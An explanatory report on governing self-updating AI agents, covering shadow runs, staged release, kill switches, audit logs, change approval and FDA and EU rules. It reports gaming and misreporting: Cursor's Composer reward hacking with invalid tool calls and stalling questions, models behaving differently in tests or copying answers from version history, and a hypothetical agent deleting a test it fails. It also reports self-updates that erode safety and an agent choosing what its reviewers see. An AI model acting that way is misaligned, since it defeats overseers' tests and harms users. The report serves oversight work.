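# Shadow Runs, Kill Switches and Staged Autonomy for AI Agents That Update Themselves

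## Agents that update themselves, and the safeguards around them

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task on its own. It plans a step, acts through software, checks the result and adjusts, until it finishes or needs a person. Most agents change only when their developers release a new version, but some also update themselves from their own experience, sometimes several times a day. Operators of self-updating agents have to decide how much freedom to give a system that may soon differ from the one they tested. Their methods come largely from fields that already manage risky or changing systems, such as web software, share trading, driverless cars and medicine. They test each updated version before it can act, release it gradually, keep a way to stop it, record what it does, and give it more freedom only when the evidence supports doing so.

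### The agent and its harness

Anthropic's policy post *Trustworthy agents in practice* defines an agent as a model that directs its own processes and tool use, whereas older automation followed a fixed script. For example, an agent asked to file the receipts from a business trip reads each photo, fills in the claim and submits it. If the expense system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent has to work out what to do next, because no programmer specified that step in advance.

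The model only produces output, mostly text. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, files and accounts and carries out its actions, such as turning "submit this expense" into an actual submission. *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (Liu, 2026), a United Nations University report, gives the harness four functions. It stands between the model's output and the outside world, keeps track of the work from one model call to the next, restricts which actions the model may take, and stores memory and recovery information outside the model. Anthropic uses "harness" only for the instructions and guardrails, and counts tools and environment separately. Liu's broader definition suits an operator better, since the operator has to control all of these parts.

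The harness can greatly affect an agent's performance. In an early demonstration that Liu cites, putting GPT-3.5 inside a loop that let it revise its own work raised its score on a set of coding problems from 48.1% to 95.1%, higher than the newer GPT-4 scored in a single attempt. A more recent benchmark, WildClawBench, keeps the tasks and files the same and swaps only the harness, and the results still change. Liu concludes that testers should evaluate the model and harness as a pair. These results also imply that editing a harness file can change an agent as much as replacing its model, so an approval that covers only the model leaves out much of what determines the agent's behavior.

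### Four things that can change

Researchers mostly call self-updating agents "self-evolving". *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey that draws on 683 papers, applies the term when an agent's own observations, actions, feedback or records of past runs update something the agent will use again, and so change its later behaviour. An agent that writes notes and later acts on them qualifies, but one that only looks things up in a fixed set of documents does not.

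Chen and colleagues write the agent at step *t* as

A_t = (Θ_t, M_t, T_t, W_t)

where Θ stands for the model's weights, M for memory, T for tools and skills, and W for workflow. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) divides the agent in nearly the same way.

Weights are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. They change when someone trains the model on data from its use, as the company Cursor does with its coding model.

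Memory is what an agent keeps from one session to the next. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduced "dreaming" as a research preview in May 2026. In dreaming, a scheduled process reads an agent's past sessions and stored memories, extracts patterns and tidies the memories. *ReCreate* (2026) describes ExpeL, a research system that distils records of earlier attempts into rules for later ones.

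Tools are programs that an agent can call, and skills are saved procedures, often plain text files, that it loads for a certain kind of job. *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (2026) describes research in which agents create, reuse and improve tools while they work. For example, an agent that repeatedly converts the same spreadsheet might write a converter and save it for reuse.

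Workflow is the order of the steps and the division of labour among several agents. *FlowEvo* (2026), a research example, evolves workflows and executable skills together. The boundaries between categories are loose. The Agent Workflow Memory system stores fragments of past workflows and replays them on similar tasks. *ReCreate* classes it as memory, but it could as easily count as workflow.

For an operator, the big practical difference is between weights and everything else an agent can update. A person can usually open a memory note or a skill file and read what changed, and Liu notes that staff who know the subject can correct such a file without retraining anything. Nobody can read an update to billions of weights that way. But because skill files are so easy to change, anything that can write to one can alter what the agent does from then on, including the agent itself after a day of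 misleading inputs.

### Who makes the change

Updates also differ in who makes them. Chen and colleagues describe updating as a formal loop. The agent acts and leaves a record, which feedback then scores. Some mechanism proposes candidates, which are possible new versions of the agent not yet adopted. A selection rule picks one candidate or none. If it picks one, a final step puts that candidate into service in place of the incumbent, the current version. Whoever controls selection and that final step controls how the agent will behave next.

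Developers ordinarily control an agent's updates. *Next-Generation Agentic Reinforcement Learning Systems Enable Self-Evolving Agents* (Yan, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the routine at companies. People inspect records of the agent's work, define new tests, edit prompts, add tool descriptions, perhaps retrain the model, and redeploy. This is slow, but a person sees every change. In an automatic training loop, software runs the same stages. Developers write the rules for what counts as good and what counts as a pass, but they don't have to look at any particular update. With the most autonomy, the agent changes itself while it works, by saving a note or rewriting a skill, and the change may take effect in the next task.

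Yan and colleagues want companies to move from the manual routine to governed self-updating, in which a control system matches the repair to the failure. The system would add a memory entry for a missing fact, patch a skill when a procedure keeps going wrong, and update the weights only for broad failures that persist across customers and tasks. Every change would have to be reversible and first pass tests on replayed past work. This is a position paper, and the prototype covers only weight updates, so most of the system remains a proposal.

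### Cursor's five-hour loop

Cursor makes a code editor with AI built in, and its loop is an unusually well-described case of automatic updating in a commercial product. It began with Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how a keystroke becomes a training signal. RL is reinforcement learning: the model tries things, each attempt earns a number (the reward), and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more common. In their simplified version, a suggestion that the user accepts earns 0.75, a suggestion that the user rejects earns −0.25, and silence earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for speaking up is

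0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

which is positive only when *p* exceeds 25%. Nobody programs the model to stay quiet when it is unsure; the arithmetic of the reward pushes it there. With more than 400 million requests a day to learn from, Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to roll out each checkpoint (a saved version of the weights) and gather data for the next. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, with an acceptance rate 28% higher. If that 28% is a relative figure, the number of accepted suggestions barely moved (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the gain was fewer interruptions.

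Cursor's *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 26, 2026) extends the method to Composer, a model that edits files and runs commands rather than just finishing lines. Cursor collects billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) from users' interactions with the current checkpoint and converts the users' responses into rewards. Training software then calculates how to adjust the weights. The new checkpoint goes through a set of evaluations, including the company's own CursorBench, to check for significant regressions. If the results are good, Cursor deploys it. The cycle takes about five hours, so a new Composer can reach users several times a day. The short cycle also helps training, because the method works best with data from the version being trained, and any change to the weights makes existing data out of date.

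Cursor reports the benefit from A/B tests on Composer 1.5, which compared outcomes for users given different versions. The model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response delay fell by 10.3%. These company figures are plausible and modest, but they come without sample sizes or margins of error. They also measure only what users notice soon after an edit, so they miss later problems such as a security hole that surfaces in three months.

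The same post reports two faults, which are more informative to an operator than the gains. Both are cases of reward hacking, in which training raises the score without making the agent better at its job.

The first concerned tool calls, the structured requests Composer uses to read files or run commands. Cursor's software originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid call. As an invented example, suppose success scores 1, failure scores −1, and a hard task has a 30% chance of success. A genuine attempt would score −0.4 on average, while an invalid call would avoid any penalty because the example would be discarded. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting those calls as failures.

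The second fault was that Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user a clarifying question. Part of the reward depended on the edits it made, and code it never wrote could not count against it. This fault was subtler than the first and hard to see in any single conversation, because asking is often right. But nothing in the reward counteracted it, and Jackson and colleagues write that editing rates would have dropped steeply if the company had not intervened. They caught the problem through monitoring and changed the reward.

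Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes such cheating easier to catch, since real users with work to finish complain where a benchmark would record a higher score. The argument has some merit, but it holds only if the reward captures what users want, and both faults arose where it did not. Users must also notice the problem quickly, which programmers often do but people in other lines of work often cannot. Reward hacking also occurs outside live training. Cursor found it while training Composer 2.5 on artificial tasks and used AI monitoring tools to diagnose it, according to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026).

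### Why a passed test does not carry over

The central problem with self-updating agents is that evidence gathered on one version may not hold for the next, and most of the safeguards are ways of managing this problem. A test result applies to a particular combination of weights, memory, skills and workflow. Developers who release a new model every few months can test each one at length. But if an agent produces a new version every five hours, a two-week trial would span up to 67 versions, and such short-lived versions are hard to analyze statistically.

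The old evidence keeps some value, because successive checkpoints resemble each other closely and most updates are probably harmless. But small changes add up. In a hypothetical case, each checkpoint edits code 1% less often than the one before. A test that compares each candidate only with its predecessor might pass every one, yet after a week of updates every five hours, the editing rate would be down by more than a quarter.

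Memory and skills pose a different problem, because an update can be true and useful in the context where the agent wrote it but unsafe where the agent later applies it. Chen and colleagues describe a typical path in which an observation becomes evidence, then an instruction, then a standing policy that can trigger actions. This can happen without an attacker or a false statement, and in some experiments agents became less safe after learning only from harmless tasks. The researchers conclude that an update needs a safety check when it is added and another when the agent reuses it. They also found little research on whether a repair lasts once the agent resumes learning.

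Even a test of the right version can mislead. Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the model can sometimes tell when an environment is fake and behaves differently there. AI Engineer's *Recursive Model Improvement* (2026), a write-up of a talk by Cursor's Lee Robinson, reports that agents searched a project's version history for the finished answer to the problem they were given. A good score on such a test is weak evidence of how the agent will perform when there is no answer to find.

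### A hypothetical refund agent

To estimate the size of these risks, suppose an online shop has an agent that handles 2,000 refund requests a day. The average refund is $40, so an agent that granted every request would pay out $80,000 a day, or roughly $3,300 an hour. The model's weights never change, but every night the agent reviews the day's cases and rewrites its memory and skills, much as Anthropic's dreaming feature does on a schedule, so a slightly different agent starts work each morning.

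Suppose that one rainy day twelve customers truthfully report soaked parcels, and that night the agent saves a note that water damage claims need no photo. The note is a fair summary of those twelve cases but a terrible rule, because once word gets round, 100 false claims a day would cost the shop $4,000 a day. The feedback may well make things worse. Yan and colleagues list refunds and satisfaction signals among the things a customer support agent should learn from, and refunded customers tend to be satisfied. A score based on satisfaction alone would therefore favour generous notes, much as Composer's reward favoured questions.

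### What each safeguard limits, and when

A shadow run tests the new version before it can act. The new version receives live requests, and the harness records its decisions without carrying them out, so the shop can spot the missing photos before it loses any money.

Staged release limits how many people a fault affects once the candidate begins to act. It usually starts with a canary release, in which the new version handles a small share of the work. At 1% of requests, the refund agent's candidate would decide 20 cases a day, worth about $800. If they go badly, the shop restores the earlier version, which is called a rollback, but this does not recover money already paid.

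A kill switch is a mechanism outside the agent's reach that ends the agent's ability to act. It limits how long harm lasts once it has started, and ideally leaves things in a safe state, such as a queue of requests waiting for staff.

Audit logs record the agent's actions and updates in a form that the agent cannot alter. They are mainly useful after something has gone wrong, when people can use them to find out which version adopted the water-damage rule, when it did so, and which customers it paid wrongly.

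Autonomy stages set how much human review each kind of action gets before the agent takes it. They range from shadow runs only to acting without review, and they limit the damage the agent can do before a person looks. Anthropic already offers a simple version that lets users always allow an action, require approval for it, or block it. The shop might let its agent pay refunds under $50 without review, send larger ones to a clerk, and raise the limit only after the agent's record supports it.

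## Deciding what the agent may change without new approval

An operator first decides which updates the agent may adopt without asking anyone. An agent that rewrites its memory every night could propose thirty changes by morning, most of them trivial, and a person who has to approve them all will soon stop reading them. But an operator who allows every change without review has no say in what the agent becomes. The sensible course is to sort possible changes into four groups: those the agent may adopt automatically, those that must first pass tests, those that need a person's approval, and those the agent may never make.

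### Sorting changes by what they could do

The consequences of a change are a better guide to whether it needs approval than the component it alters. The refund agent's costly note about water damage was a one-sentence change to memory, and a rule that restricted only weights would have allowed it. The operator should ask what the agent would do differently, how much harm that could do before anyone noticed, and whether anyone could undo it. The component matters mainly because it determines which checks are possible. Nobody can read a weight update, for example, so the person approving one has to judge it by its test results.

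*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) matches the type of check to the type of requirement. Ordinary software enforces fixed rules, such as which tools the agent may use and how much it may spend. People review changes with large or unclear consequences. A trained classifier can help sort changes, but it should not be the only safeguard against unacceptable ones. A candidate update that fails a mandatory check is rejected, however well it scores elsewhere. Lonkar has tested only the statistical part of the scheme, and only in a simulation, so we don't yet know how well the full scheme would work on a real agent.

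For the hypothetical refund agent, six proposed changes might sort like this:

| Proposed change | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Record that a customer prefers Spanish | Automatic | It affects wording, not payment |
| Rewrite the skill that reads couriers' tracking pages | Tests | An error could cause wrong payments, but past cases have known answers |
| Save a note that water damage claims need no photo | A person | It changes who gets paid |
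| Install a fraud-checking tool from a public code site | Tests, then a person | It would give a stranger's code access to customer data |
| Raise the limit for refunds without review from $50 to $100 | Forbidden | The agent would be widening its own permission |
| Delete a test case that the agent keeps failing | Forbidden | The agent would be marking its own work |

Tests alone would probably miss the flaw in the photo note, though a clerk would spot it in seconds. If the shop replayed last month's claims with the note in effect, the results might look excellent, because those customers did not know about the rule and were not trying to exploit it.

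The harness should sort the changes, because an agent can mislabel its own. It also shouldn't rely on the agent's description alone. A free-text note could say that a customer prefers Spanish and never has to send photos, and the photo exemption is a payment rule. The automatic group should therefore accept only entries in a fixed format, such as a language code in a language field, and anything else should go to a stricter group.

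### Controls the agent may not touch

The agent should be forbidden from changing its permissions, spending limits, tests, logs or kill switch, because the operator relies on them to catch or contain a bad update. If an update can alter them, one bad update can remove the protection against the next. For example, a daily spending limit caps the loss even when the tests miss a fault and nobody reads the logs, but only if the agent cannot raise the limit.

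An agent can damage its controls without ill intent. Suppose the refund agent learns, correctly, that one test blocks many of its proposals. Deleting the test would get more proposals adopted and make every later report look better. Cursor's Composer found a similar trick by chance with its invalid tool calls.

Only the agent is forbidden to make these changes. Staff can still raise the refund limit, using accounts whose passwords the agent never holds. The deployment checklist in *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) has a softer rule, under which any attempt to change the agent's fundamental goals or safety constraints triggers a human review. This can work, but it lets the agent keep sending the same request to a tired reviewer. Refusing such requests outright avoids this problem and has little downside if staff can start the change themselves.

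### How self-updating goes wrong without an attacker

The same paper contains the best-known experiments on why updates need such scrutiny. Shao and colleagues call self-updating that leads to unintended harm "misevolution", and they tested for it separately in the agent's model, memory, tools and workflow.

For the model, they examined Absolute-Zero, a method in which a model sets itself coding problems and trains on its attempts to solve them. They compared four models trained this way with their original versions. On HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests, the share of safe responses fell in all four, by between 4.5 and 7.8 percentage points. The two coding models' refusal rates for requests to write malicious code fell much further, from 31.3% to 0.6% in one and from 32.5% to 5.0% in the other. The researchers saw safety decline even where the self-made training data contained nothing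 explicitly harmful.

They also tested SEAgent, which operates a computer through its screen and plans its own training around recent failures. On RiOSWorld, a benchmark of risky computer tasks, its rate of unsafe completions rose from 39.5% before self-training to 55.3% after. On tasks involving phishing websites, the rate rose from 18.2% to 71.4%. The agent lost much of its caution while learning to finish more work, although its unsafe rate on reCAPTCHA tasks fell from 44.4% to 12.5%.

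The memory experiments did not change the model's weights. A coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through a set of software problems for three rounds and distilled strategies from them. When it used those strategies, its refusal rate for malicious code requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the rate at which it produced such code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

A second memory experiment resembles the refund agent's situation. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of past actions and their ratings, and gave them to seven leading models of the time. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro each chose the action with the best past ratings in more than 60% of cases, even though it went against the interests of the user or the business. Without the histories, none of the seven models chose that action in any case.

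The researchers wrote those histories by hand, so they also ran a live version, in which one model dealt with simulated customers for 100 rounds and answered ten test questions after every ten rounds. It behaved steadily until round 60, when its safety collapsed. Shortly before, according to the logs, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds earn high ratings. That single case was enough to cause the collapse, which suggests that an operator who checks a sample of updates each month could easily miss the harmful one.

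For tools, the researchers gave agents two similar tasks in a row. The first was harmless and prompted the agent to write a tool, such as one that unpacks an archive. The second called for the same tool where a security flaw would matter, such as unpacking an archive that contains a malicious file path. Across 25 pairs and eight models, the agents acted unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average, ranging from 56% for the best model to 76% for the worst. The researchers did not test agents that wrote fresh code each time, so it is unclear how much of the danger came from reuse. Agents did even worse with other people's tools. When the researchers hid malicious code in copies of eight popular software projects, the most careful of six models refused to adopt the code in only 7.28% of 371 samples.

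An optimizer called AFlow ran for 20 rounds to improve an agent's workflow for ordinary coding problems. It settled on a harmless-looking workflow that makes three attempts and picks the best. But when someone asked for malicious code, the selection step favoured the most complete answer, which was often the most harmful. Refusals fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and successful attacks rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

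Simple repairs helped, but none of those to the model, memory or workflow brought an agent back to where it had started. Telling agents to treat memories as references rather than rules cut bad choices in the 40 cases from 71.8% to 51.4% on average. Asking the most careful model to check a project's safety before adopting it raised refusals from 7.28% to 69.0%. An operator can use such instructions but should still have a check outside the agent.

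### Later results

In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeated the memory result with better controls. They let agents built on seven models collect experience from harmless tasks only, then gave them harmful ones. The share of harmful tasks that the agents carried out rose for every model on all three benchmarks. To check whether longer prompts were the cause, the researchers replaced the saved experience with extra instructions of the same length. GPT-4o carried out 37% of harmful web tasks without the experience, 51% with it, and 38% with the extra instructions. The content of the experience was therefore responsible, probably because a record of finished tasks contains many examples of acting and almost none of refusing. Adding examples of refusals helped, but the agents then also refused harmless requests.

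An operator who screens updates by reading them may not catch this problem, because every saved item was harmless on its own. The operator also has to test how the agent behaves with all the saved items in effect.

*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT 5.6 Luna and Grok 4.3, as personal assistants in a simulated workspace. Agents that had updated themselves completed 47.2% of later tasks, against 35.7% for copies that had not, but they failed 43.9% of 720 safety tests where the unchanged copies failed none. The researchers had searched for tasks that the unchanged agent handled safely and the updated one did not, so this contrast overstates the risk. Across all the tasks tried during the search, the updated agents failed 1,105 times in 3,435 attempts (32%) and the unchanged agents 833 times (24%). The true effect is probably nearer this second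 comparison, although the search shaped those tasks too. Changes to tools and skills did the most damage. In one case, an agent wrote a tool that hid sensitive details only on request, when it should have hidden them by default.

*Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest argument for testing ordinary updates. In the system it describes, an agent that fails at something writes a rule for itself, and outside software replays old cases to decide whether to keep the rule. Of the 383 rules rejected after these replays, 211 (55%) fixed the failure that prompted them but made something else worse. An operator who checked only whether the update solved the original problem would have accepted all 211. The system also periodically re-tests the whole set of accepted rules, because two rules that are harmless separately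 can conflict.

These experiments show that self-updating can make an agent less safe without any attack, but they give little evidence of how often this happens in deployed systems. Most of the tests measure responses to harmful requests, which a shop's refund agent may rarely receive. The agents ran in simulations, mostly without the spending limits and human approvals that a careful operator would add, and other AI models did much of the grading. The results also may not carry over from one kind of agent to another. Jiang (2026) points out in *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* that researchers design and test each self-improvement method within a single setting. SEAgent's 55.3% is therefore a reason for caution about screen-operating agents that train themselves, but it is a poor estimate of the failure rate of other systems.

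### Ouroboros, an agent that rewrites its own core

Evidence from real use is scarce, but one case is well documented. Ouroboros is an open-source coding agent that can rewrite its prompts, its tools and the core of its harness. In *Ouroboros*, Razzhigaev, Gritsaev and colleagues (2026) describe the agent's guardrails and the first 161 days of a public copy called Hope, which has dealt with about 3,600 people over web chat, voice, email and other channels. People can suggest changes, and Hope decides which to make.

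The owner chooses one of three modes, which resemble the groups above. Light mode blocks all edits to the agent's own code. Advanced mode allows ordinary edits but protects the files that govern the agent. Pro mode also allows edits to those protected files, subject to review, which removes some changes from the forbidden group.

Software first runs basic checks on a proposed change and takes its fingerprint, a short code that would be different if even one character were edited. A panel of AI models then reviews the change against a written constitution, which the harness reloads for every task and protects from ordinary edits. The change cannot pass if too few reviewers respond. After the review, the software takes the fingerprint again to catch any alteration made before adoption.

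Other controls sit outside the agent. It cannot raise its own spending limit, and a separate supervisor program reads the operator's stop command before the agent does. Ouroboros also treats a switch to a different underlying model as an audited change, because a new model may be more capable, refuse less and cost far more without the user noticing.

By August 6, 2026, Hope had made 1,085 changes to itself, and the review had recently blocked 63.5% of attempts. That rate cannot apply to the whole period, because only about 556 of the 1,522 recorded attempts would have passed. It suggests that the reviewers were not simply approving every change, but it does not measure how many blocked changes were dangerous rather than untidy, or how many bad ones got through.

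Some of the self-repairs were plainly useful. When people complained that Hope sometimes sent the same message twice, it found the cause and fixed it. A more delicate repair involved Hope's in-depth reviews of itself, which kept failing because they included too much material. Hope rewrote the code that selects what those reviews contain. The fix may well be good, but an agent that chooses what its reviewers see has some influence over what they find.

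Razzhigaev and colleagues recorded no case of Hope resisting a shutdown. They also report the near-total deletion of a folder of unsaved changes, which triggered a rescue mechanism before the operator reset the system. Both observations are reassuring but weak evidence, because they come from the system's own developers, who followed a single copy and gave no count of shutdown attempts. The developers acknowledge that AI reviewers can share the agent's blind spots. Ouroboros's record benchmark scores add no evidence on this point, because the developers froze the agent for those tests.

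### When the agent helps write the policy

All of these arrangements assume that the operator sets the rules and the agent works within them. *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy*, a Stanford Law School critique of a risk-management standard for agents from the University of California, Berkeley, disputes this assumption. Agents pick tools, request permissions and hand tasks to other agents in ways nobody specified at the start. A fixed list of permissions may therefore fit the agent on its first day but not a month later, and a checkpoint that triggers after a set number of actions may come after the decisions that mattered.

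*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, a 2026 position paper, takes the objection further and argues that safeguards are incomplete if the agent controls how it learns or which edits to itself it accepts. Such an agent could keep performing well while corrections had less and less effect on it, so the operator would discover the problem only when trying to change its behaviour.

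The usual approach is to let the agent propose changes but not approve them. Tayebati and colleagues' agent writes its own rules, but it has no tool for editing the evaluator, the stored test cases or the record of what passed. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a stricter setup for a research agent that edits its own harness. The scoring code, hidden test data and passwords are never present in the environment where the agent works. The system rejects any edit that changes a protected file by even one byte, and it holds any update with an unusually large gain for review because the gain may come from cheating.

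The Stanford article proposes similar remedies. A person would authorize risky actions in advance, and software would compare each intended action with what the operator has approved. Those comparisons still need an approved boundary that the agent did not write. So the article is more an argument for checking every action against the boundary, and updating the boundary as the agent's work changes, than an argument against having one.

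These replies deal with an agent that edits its controls directly, but they do less about indirect influence. Lonkar notes that an update can change the score without touching the test, by changing the format of the output that the evaluator sees. Isolation also doesn't make a weak test strong. Two of the checks that Infinity Machine's operator wrote were exploitable for a full round before anyone fixed them. Tayebati and colleagues assume that the agent isn't trying to get round the gate, which is reasonable for a refund agent today but may not be for a more capable one.

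Permissions for single actions also don't prevent harm that builds up over many actions. If the refund agent may pay any refund under $50 without review, it can pay a thousand wrong refunds of $49 each, $49,000 in total, without breaking a rule. The shop also needs a limit on the daily total, and someone other than the agent has to set both limits.

### Changes approved in advance by law

Medical device regulators faced this problem before most AI companies did. A manufacturer ordinarily needs new clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to make a significant change to a device. That rule suits a pacemaker better than software that improves with data. In 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit power to authorize a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new submission. The FDA finalized its guidance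 on such plans for AI in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.

A plan has three parts. The description of modifications lists the changes the manufacturer intends to make. The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the software, and test and release each change, including the test results that count as a pass. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the protocol controls the risks. For example, the maker of software that flags strokes on brain scans might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners, and to release an update only if it catches at least as many strokes as before. Extending the software to tumours would normally fall outside the plan and need a new submission.

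The EU's AI Act has a comparable rule for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring. The provider must show that such a system meets the Act's requirements before putting it on the market, and again after a "substantial modification". This means a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that keep learning after release, changes that the provider fixed in advance and described in the technical documentation at the first assessment are explicitly excluded under Article 43.

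These high-risk duties do not apply yet because an amending law postponed them. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the new dates are December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. The earlier date is for uses the Act itself lists, such as hiring, and the later one is for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

A refund agent would probably count as neither a medical device nor a high-risk system, but the shop could still use the same format, with a list of permitted changes, a test for each, and a written account of what could go wrong. Both laws are written for providers who know in advance what will change. That is realistic for software that retrains on new data for the same task, but the operator of an agent that invents new skills cannot list the changes beforehand. The operator can at most decide in advance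 which files the agent may write, which tools a new skill may call and which tests it must pass.

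## Running an update in shadow before it acts

A shadow run is the most realistic way to test an update without putting customers at risk. Shadow runs are simple for software that makes a single prediction, such as a fraud score. They are much harder for an agent, because its later steps depend on the effects of its earlier ones, and those effects never happen in a shadow run.

### The procedure

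The operator starts by freezing the candidate, which means saving its weights, memory, skills, workflow and harness settings under one version number and switching off the nightly rewriting for that copy. Otherwise the candidate would change during the test. The incumbent needs freezing too, because a comparison with a system that keeps changing proves little. If an outside company supplies the model, the operator should also record the model's version. *AURA* (2026), which describes agents that diagnose faults in recommendation software, notes that a new model version can shift the results even when the prompts stay the same.

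Next, the harness copies each incoming request to both versions and sends only the incumbent's answer to the customer. The candidate should get the same files at the same time, but not the incumbent's answer, which it might copy.

The operator must also separate the tools that read from the tools that write. Looking up an order is a read, while paying a refund, emailing a customer or saving a note to memory shared with the incumbent is a write. The harness blocks every write, either by refusing it or by returning a simulated reply, such as "refund accepted", so that the candidate can carry on. An unclassified tool should count as a write tool. Giving the candidate accounts without payment permission is safer still, because a bug in the blocking code then cannot move any money.

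For each case, the harness records the exact action the candidate proposed, including the amount and the account. The candidate's own summary is not enough. In an early run of AURA, one stage invented 904 session identifiers and attached real collection names to them, which made them look plausible. Software can catch this by checking every identifier against the real records.

The operator then compares the candidate's proposals with what the incumbent or a human did, case by case, because totals can hide most of the disagreement. In an example from *Shadow deployment*, a page in the manual for the rules engine ezrules, a proposed rule held 612 of 4,820 events and the live rule held 391. The totals differ by 221, but the rules could disagree on anywhere from 221 to 1,003 events, depending on how many events both rules held.

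Some disagreement is noise, since a language model can answer the same question differently twice. *Iterate on an LLM, Serve on an SLM* (2026), which describes training a small model to copy a larger one's business decisions, measured this noise on a random sample of 150 cases. An operator can measure it by running the incumbent twice on the same requests. If the incumbent's two answers differ on 2% of requests, a candidate that differs from it on 3% has probably changed very little.

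Finally, people sort the disagreements by consequence. Suppose the refund candidate differs from the incumbent on 120 of a day's 2,000 requests. In 90 of them only the wording differs. In 18 the candidate refuses a refund that the incumbent paid, and in 12 it pays one that the incumbent refused or questioned. The overall agreement rate of 94% doesn't show that 30 of the disagreements involve money. A clerk should read all 30 and a sample of the rest. The shop should not aim for perfect agreement, because a candidate that improves on the incumbent has to differ from it somewhere.

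*Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for recording work that people and agents share, lists other things to compare, including how often the agent declines to decide, how long it takes, what it costs, and whether it performs steadily across teams and shifts. The protocol sets no pass marks because the tolerable error rate depends on the work. The length of the run also depends on the work.

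### Replaying stored cases

A replay is a related test that uses stored inputs instead of live ones. It usually comes first because it is quick and repeatable. The shop could run thirty candidates through the same week of claims in an afternoon. *Governed Self-Evolution for Autonomous Investing* (2026), which describes trading agents that learn from their own record, uses replay to isolate the effect of a single lesson. Software passes recorded inputs through the agent's prompt with and without the lesson, keeps everything else the same, and lists which shares the agent would add, drop or resize.

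Yan and colleagues want the software that records an agent's work to sort events by whether they can be replayed exactly, approximately, or not at all. Reading a saved file might be an exact replay and repeating a web search an approximate one. A conversation with a customer can't be replayed, because the customer would now hear something different.

Replay can also overstate how well a self-updating agent performs. The refund agent writes its notes from the day's cases, so replaying those cases tests it on material it has just learned from. To prevent this, the shop would have to hold some cases back from the nightly review. A shadow run avoids the problem because it uses claims that arrive after the agent writes its notes.

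Stored data may also differ from what arrives in practice. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities*, a medical review, explains that a silent run on current patients tests whether the necessary inputs arrive reliably and whether delays or the number of alerts make a tool impractical. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, puts shadow tests at the top of its recommended layers of agent testing because they catch behaviour that a rehearsal environment cannot reproduce. AWS's *Testing, evaluation, and validation frameworks* extends this advice to whole workflows, which are harder to run in shadow.

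### Where the two paths part

Suppose a customer claims that a $40 lamp arrived soaked. The incumbent would ask for photos, but the candidate has adopted the note that water damage claims don't need them. The harness blocks the candidate's writes but lets it read the shop's real accounts.

| Step | Incumbent, acting | Candidate, in shadow |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Looks up the order | Looks up the order |
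| 2 | Asks the customer for a photo | Pays $40; the harness blocks the payment and replies "refund accepted" |
| 3 | Reads the photo, which shows a dry lamp | Receives a photo it never asked for, finds no refund on the account, and pays $40 again |
| 4 | Refuses the claim | Still finds no refund, and reports a fault in the payment system |
| 5 | Closes the case | Offers the customer $10 for the delay |

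If the candidate had been in service, it would have paid $40 at step 2, and the customer would have had no reason to send a photo. The shadow log instead contains $90 of proposed payments and a false fault report. The first $40 is a valid finding, but everything after it is an artifact of the test, because from step 3 onward the candidate is responding to a case in which that payment was never made.

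The distortion can also hide a fault. If the candidate had looked at the photo in step 3 and refused the claim, a comparison of final decisions would show both versions refusing it. The shop wouldn't notice that the candidate had been ready to pay $40.

Two runs of an agent can diverge quickly after a single different action. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) removed the action a web-browsing agent had chosen and reran the agent from the same point. One step later, the original and altered runs chose the same action in only 28% of pairs. The word overlap between the pages they had reached was 0.52, on a scale where 1 means identical vocabulary. Because the first difference was forced, the result does not measure how often two versions of an agent will disagree, but it does suggest that the steps after a disagreement are poor evidence.

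Longer tasks make this worse. If the candidate has a chance *d* of departing from the incumbent at each step, the chance that they stay together for *n* steps is

(1 − d)^n

If a shadow run has a 5% chance of diverging from the live run at each step, about 77% of five-step cases stay comparable to the end, but only 21% of thirty-step cases do. A plain shadow run therefore works reasonably well for a short refund case and badly for a coding agent that makes hundreds of tool calls.

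### Ways to follow the candidate further

Operators have four main remedies, and each leaves something untested.

| Remedy | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Judge one step at a time | The candidate's next action in situations that really occurred | Errors that build up over several of its own steps |
| Simulate the tools' replies | A whole path, including tool failures | Whether real tools and customers would respond that way |
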